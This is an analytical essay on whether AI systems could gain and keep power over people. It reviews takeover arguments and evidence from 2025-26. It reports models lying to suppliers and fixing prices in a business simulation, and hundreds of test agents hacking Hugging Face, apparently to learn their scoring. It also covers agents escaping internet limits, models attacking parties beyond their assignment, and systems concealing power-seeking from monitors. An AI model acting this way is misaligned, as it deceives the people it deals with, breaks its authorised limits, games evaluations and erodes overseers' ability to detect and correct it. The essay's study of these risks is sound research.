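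To explain how AI systems might gain a strong position, Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees can quickly design a vaccine when a pandemic begins, and they can help a candidate win a Senate race or an army win a war. People who refused their help would lose to people who accepted it, so the chimpanzees would gain influence without having to escape. He is more cautious about the usual comparison between humans and other apes, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

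He also says more than most about the opposition. Defenders would have AI too, and several power-seeking systems might compete with each other. An AI that outperforms the best individual won't necessarily outperform the best organisation with the best tools. He also names a possible obstacle to many of the routes to power he lists. For example, a hacker has to beat the defences in use at the time, and a chip factory costs billions and is hard to hide.

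His list shows what a route to power might include but doesn't trace a complete one. The 40 per cent is therefore a personal judgement, and he calls his estimates unstable. He thinks people might well contain some harmful incidents and then pass stricter laws, as they restricted nuclear power after accidents. But he also notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that climate change remains unsolved despite warnings.

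It's hard to say what pattern of incidents would be evidence against his view. He expects more capable systems to make fewer detectable attempts to gain power, because they will be better at predicting which ones would get caught. A fall in incidents could therefore mean that engineers have solved the problem or that the systems have learned to hide it. But if a system behaved well in a surprise test, when it had good reason to believe nobody was watching, this would be some evidence that it wasn't hiding anything.

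### When AI gains power and people keep theirs

Bales asks when people would lose power because AI systems gained it. Besides domination and disenfranchisement, he considers incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to make a decent life.

AI systems might have reason to control people to use our labour or to stop us interfering. Both reasons apply only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the systems are strong enough to overpower us but weak enough to need our work or fear our resistance. This zone may not exist, but if it does, AI that improves gradually might pass through it. Even then, trade might work better than force. Countries often buy what they could try to seize, because wars are expensive and the stronger side sometimes loses.

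A system with unlimited ambitions could harm us without wanting to control anyone. It might take the land and energy we depend on, much as someone who poisons a forest harms people he has never met. The Goldilocks zone is irrelevant in this case, because we would be harmed whether or not we were useful or threatening to the system. How likely this is depends on whether AI systems have goals so vast that achieving them would require everything, which Bales thinks is an open question.

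Bales also imagines AI systems controlling the rest of the Milky Way while humans keep Earth. We would have almost no say in what happened in the galaxy, but we could live well and run our own affairs. If we kept control of our own future, this would hardly be a takeover. He suggests that AI systems might leave us alone out of a minimal concern for us, or because we had weapons that could survive an attack and hit back.

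Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such deterrence would work, because it requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power and a superintelligence might be vastly more powerful than we are. But a weak country can deter a strong one if it can do enough damage. Karnofsky relies on the same mechanism when he says that governments might hesitate to attack an AI headquarters. Whether people could threaten something a superintelligence valued depends on weapons and back-up copies, which the phrase "vastly more powerful" doesn't describe.

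People might also have AI allies. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model in which each superintelligent system has a probability p of sharing our goals. If there is only one system, we survive with probability p. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the friendly ones end up with roughly a fraction p of the world's resources. If p is one half, a cautious person would prefer the certainty of half the resources to an even chance of getting all or nothing. But Cappelen and colleagues add that the systems might fight instead, that it might be easy for hostile ones to destroy us anyway, and that making a system friendly might make it weaker.

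### Handing power over

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how people could lose control without any machine planning a coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that mistreats its citizens risks strikes, lost taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire. If AI systems do the work and the fighting and generate most of the tax revenue, the government risks much less by ignoring its citizens. Each ministry or company has a reason to automate because its rivals are doing so, even if hardly anyone would choose the combined result.

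They argue that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For instance, companies that depend on AI might lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment might make voters less inclined to object. Like automated firms, states and culture could drift away from human interests.

In the account by Kulveit and his co-authors, AI systems need only be good at ordinary jobs. The systems gain their position because people give it to them, and opposition weakens because strikes have less force when employers need less human labor. If wages fell to a small share of national income and governments still responded to voters just as before, that would be evidence against the account.

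Some countries provide a partial test. States that live on oil revenue need little tax from their citizens, and some political scientists have argued that this makes their governments less accountable. The evidence is disputed, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, is still one. Pensioners do little paid work but keep a lot of political influence through their votes and savings. We have never seen a state that could do without nearly everybody, though. Norway still needs plenty of workers, and pensioners live among younger people who expect to retire one day.

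This argument doesn't support the power premise, because it doesn't require any system to be superintelligent or to try to take over. AI systems could still end up in control against human wishes if people came to regret the arrangement and could no longer undo it. The tautology objection doesn't apply here, because the argument doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

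Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the demand for a detailed account of how a takeover would happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a player can be confident of losing to Stockfish, a very strong chess program, without being able to predict its moves. They likewise expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity, probably by means we wouldn't think of. They compare us to Aztecs who see a strange ship arrive and don't know that guns exist.

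The inference about Stockfish is sound. If one chess player is rated 800 points above another on the same scale, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The ratings support this prediction because they come from earlier games played under the same rules, from the same starting position and against opponents of known strength. Although ratings only summarize past results, using them to predict the next game isn't circular, because the prediction could fail.

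Stockfish's rating is a poor guide to how it would do from a different starting position, such as one without its queen, and programmers have had to explore such questions by experiment. A version of another program, Leela, that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games, so great skill can make up for some disadvantages. It can't make up for all of them, because a program left with only its king can't give checkmate and so can't win.

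Nobody knows where the equivalent point lies for a takeover. A machine that starts on one company's computers, with no property and no soldiers, is at a disadvantage of unknown size. Its opponents can also refuse to play by the rules, as someone losing to Stockfish can by closing the laptop. The two sides disagree about whether people could do the equivalent to a superintelligence, and we can't settle the question by looking at chess.

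The example of the Aztecs is a reasonable warning against assuming that we know every available move. Our understanding of biology and the human mind is poor enough to leave room for unpleasant surprises. But we can't infer from the existence of unknown moves how many would work from a given position, or whether defenders with AI would discover them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it towards chosen outcomes. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem where human performance leaves much room for improvement. Steering is close to getting what one wants. If seizing a country from its government counts as a steering problem, their definition already includes much of what they use the chess analogy to support.

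A rating could predict takeover only if it came from contests that resemble takeover. The opponents would need to know they were under attack, have AI systems of their own and be free to change the rules, and the machine would have to start without authority over them. A series of contests against stronger and stronger opponents would be more useful than a single win. If a machine beat the security staff of small firms nine times in ten, those of large banks half the time and a national intelligence agency almost never, that would be a reason to doubt the power premise. Equal success against all three would be a reason to take the premise more seriously.

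## Evidence on whether AI systems turn skill into control

Researchers have set AI systems against champion debaters and professional forecasters, companies have let AI systems run shops, and in July 2026 AI agents taking a security test broke into a real company. Nobody has run a contest that closely resembles an AI takeover, but these results bear on whether AI systems can influence and predict people, acquire resources, act together, and keep going when people try to stop them.

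### Persuading people

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people competed as persuaders.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Chats in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much more each kind of human persuader moved people than the control chat did, and how much more the AI systems moved people than the human persuaders did.

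| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This training made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

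In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

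So the experiments provide no evidence that AI systems have an insight into human nature that good debaters lack. A messaging service could probably remove much of the AI systems' advantage by limiting how much anyone can send. That would help little if the AI system ran the messaging service, which is another case where power comes from skill and position together.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. This fading matters less for takeover if the AI only needs to persuade a guard to open a door than if it needs an army to stay persuaded for years.

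None of this evidence directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. Donating part of a bonus costs money, but someone who gives 21p to a children's charity may be glad she did. The participants had also volunteered to take part, and nobody argued the other side. In an election or a coup, the people being persuaded would also hear from opponents, who might have AI systems too.

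There is still some support for the AI Futures Project's warning against treating the best performers so far as the limit. World champion debaters seemed a reasonable guess at the limit for arguing about policy, but they lost to AI when arguing in text.

A proper test of the prediction would give people a reason to resist. An experimenter could give each participant £50 and a secret code, explain truthfully that anyone who reveals the code loses the money, and see whether AI systems get more codes than experienced salespeople or negotiators do. If the AI systems won easily, even when participants had been warned and could ask a friend for advice, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. If both the AI systems and the humans got almost no codes, that would suggest that ordinary self-interest is a better defence than the debating results imply.

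### Predicting what people will do

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. Researchers have tested this one more directly. The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, or "bots", with people since 2024. Its questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, are settled within a few months. Metaculus combines its professional forecasters' answers into a team forecast, does the same for the best bots, and scores the bot team against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

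| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score. Neither of the 2026 gaps is large enough to rule out chance. In spring, the two teams answered 99 of the same questions, and the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,300 questions (99 × 3.6²). Still, nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

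Other comparisons are more favourable to the bots but less rigorous. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. Forecasters on Metaculus had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15 per cent. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches.

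In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's own test. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model might have been copying them. These are fair points, although Good Judgment has an interest here because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. Its citation of reports that Metaculus's professionals were beating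 AI by a large margin is less convincing, because that margin nearly vanished in 2026.

The evidence so far is consistent with the forecasting prediction, since AI systems have caught up with a team of trained people but haven't meaningfully outperformed it. The AI Futures Project can reply that the bots gained nearly 20 points in about a year and that there is no obvious reason for their gains to stop at parity. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that parity is what we should expect if both the bots and the people are approaching a limit set by chance.

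In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls forecasting a great test case. If the bots level off near the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If the bots keep improving, we should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026, Alexander expected that we would have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

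This works only if both sides agree on what counts as a human forecaster. In their guide for the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say that human ability includes our mastery of tools, including AI, so better AI can improve human forecasting too. That is reasonable up to a point, but if a person who copies a bot's answer counts as a human forecaster, no bot can beat the best humans, and the prediction becomes true by definition. Their original wording, which allowed teams of people with "simple automated tools", is easier to test.

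Even a clear win for the bots would be only partial evidence about takeover, because a plotter needs to know how the army will respond if he bribes a particular general, not just whether the general will retire by June. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a new test, and its results will be more relevant to the power premise than another season of questions on topics like Tesla.

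### Making money and running a business

A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander asked a developer with the same story whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would have made him one of the richest people alive. He said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar systems had begun to compete for what was left.

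The story shows that skill at prediction can produce wealth very quickly, and that the wealth can stop growing once the market has no mistakes left to exploit. The account and the profits belonged to a person, who could have switched the system off and kept the money, so the story doesn't show an AI system gaining resources for itself.

Shops are a better test of whether AI systems can manage without such an owner. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and lost money overall. In a second phase, with newer models and better cost-tracking software, most of the loss-making weeks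 disappeared.

The customers at Anthropic were mostly friendly, but those at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the same companies installed another machine, were not. Joanna Stern, in "We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine" (2025), describes how her colleagues persuaded the system to give its stock away. When Andon added a second AI system to supervise the first, a journalist forged documents from a board of directors, and prices fell to zero again. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt, having bought a PlayStation and a live fish. It could run a shop tolerably well until people set out to exploit it, and that would be a serious weakness in a system trying to take control.

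Andon also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending business for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 did well partly by cheating. It promised refunds that it didn't pay, lied to suppliers and, in a version with rivals, arranged to fix prices with them. The systems are improving quickly and can use dishonest methods that nobody suggested to them, but both models finished far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon estimated a good strategy could earn.

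Running a business also requires staying on course for a long time. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A system's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

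A horizon of sixteen hours would be short for a takeover. If a system succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks and has the same chance of ruining a task in each hour of work, it succeeds at a 40-hour task with a probability of 0.5^(40/16), or about 18 per cent, and at a 160-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. This simple model is too pessimistic for a system that can notice and correct its mistakes. METR also found that horizons were doubling every few months. But the model is too optimistic about a takeover in another respect, because METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems that a computer can mark, and nobody is trying to make the system fail.

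Supporters of the power premise can cite the trend, while critics can cite the PlayStation incident. One test would be to let AI systems run real businesses for a year without human rescue, against competitors with equally good AI and with customers who are free to cheat them. If the businesses grew faster than similar ones run by people, AI systems could plausibly build up resources wherever someone let them hold an account. The test would not show whether they could keep the money against the wishes of the account's legal owner.

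### Acting together

The strongest evidence that many copies can cooperate comes from an accident in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing for their ability to find security flaws broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

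In this case, hundreds of agents organised themselves within days, without being told to, and attacked a company unrelated to their task. Critics of the takeover argument have often asked how machines would organise a conspiracy, and this supports Karnofsky's assumption that copies could coordinate. The incident is harder to dismiss than a laboratory demonstration because the victim was real.

But the Hugging Face agents were all taking the same kind of test, so they all stood to gain from learning how it worked. They didn't have to choose between doing their own jobs and helping others with different ones, as many copies would in Karnofsky's scenario.

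About 500 agents also stayed out of the attack. Whether agents like these would warn a human matters more than whether they join in. As with the hundred coup plotters earlier, a plot by 1,200 agents would almost certainly leak if each had even a 1 per cent independent chance of reporting it. But the decisions of copies of one model may well be correlated. This can also help the defenders, because if developers could train one copy to report plots reliably, most of the others would probably report them too.

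Researchers could test this without waiting for another accident by giving copies of a model different tasks and owners, having one propose a scheme that would harm the owners, and counting how many join, refuse or report it. The copies would have to believe the scheme was real, since they might behave better in an obvious test. Widespread cooperation among copies with different tasks would remove one of the main reasons for doubting Karnofsky's scenario. If even a few per cent of copies reliably raised the alarm, large conspiracies would be much less likely to succeed.

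Cooperation also doesn't make a group good at everything. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. Metaculus combined the bots' separate forecasts, so they couldn't discuss the questions or divide up the work. Still, 300 million copies might be far better than one copy at searching for security flaws but hardly better at predicting what a president will do next.

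### Whether people can still stop them

An AI system that wanted to seize control would probably have to break into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can do this in simulations. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With a fixed computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

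These simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that a system could break into one of the many companies that barely defend themselves. AISI said it couldn't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended target.

AISI has also found that a system may attack without being asked. In September 2026 it reported on simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The model completed an attack on parties outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish that such attacks become more common as capability increases.

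In the real incidents of 2026, people were slow to notice but able to act once they did. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April.

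Delays like these could decide whether a plot succeeds, and a small improvement in hiding can help an intruder more than a large improvement in planning. If defenders have a 20 per cent chance each day of noticing an intruder, a plan that needs nine days of secrecy has a 13 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and one that needs thirty days has about a 0.1 per cent chance. If the intruder hides well enough to cut the daily chance to 2 per cent, the thirty-day plan has a 55 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

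In response, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

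These pauses support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can withhold power from systems that misbehave. A company gave up time and money, and no model prevented it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also write in their guide that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That is hard to reconcile with the summer of 2026, when the two companies with perhaps the most experience of running such systems failed several times to contain them in tests the companies had designed themselves.

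The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while systems are near human level, mainly because it gives people more time. It doubts that control will last, and borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal but no password will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The joke is about determined opponents with ample resources, though, and a superintelligent system might have Mossad's skill but none of its agents, money or legal protection.

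People also have to be willing to stop. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so shelving its predecessor had delayed OpenAI by a few months at most. By then, OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders working inside the company do at least some evaluation. That might help people notice problems sooner, but a government or company that fears losing a race could still ignore the findings.

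A convincing test of whether people can control an AI system would give the system a realistic but harmless network, tell it to keep running for as long as possible, and have a skilled team with its own AI tools try to shut the system down. The testers could repeat this with stronger systems and with systems that start with more access. If the defenders kept winning as the AI systems improved, the case that people can control them would be much stronger. The evidence would favor the AI Futures Project's side of the argument if each new generation of systems lasted longer against defenders with equally new tools.

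### Skill, position and keeping power

Most of this evidence is about skill rather than control, and the AI systems went back to answering questions afterward. A system that beats a world champion debater or predicts an election gains no control unless someone acts on its arguments or predictions.

There is some evidence, though less, that AI systems can use their skill to gain a position. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had given them, which contradicts the strongest version of the view that AI systems have only the power people choose to grant. The profits on Kalshi are weaker evidence, because they improved a developer's position rather than the system's.

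To show that it can also keep power, a system would have to hold on to something valuable while people who knew about it did their best to take it back. None of the 2026 incidents tested this. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents, and the agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, not lasting control of anything. The attack showed that security was weak, but not whether the agents could have kept control against people trying to remove them.
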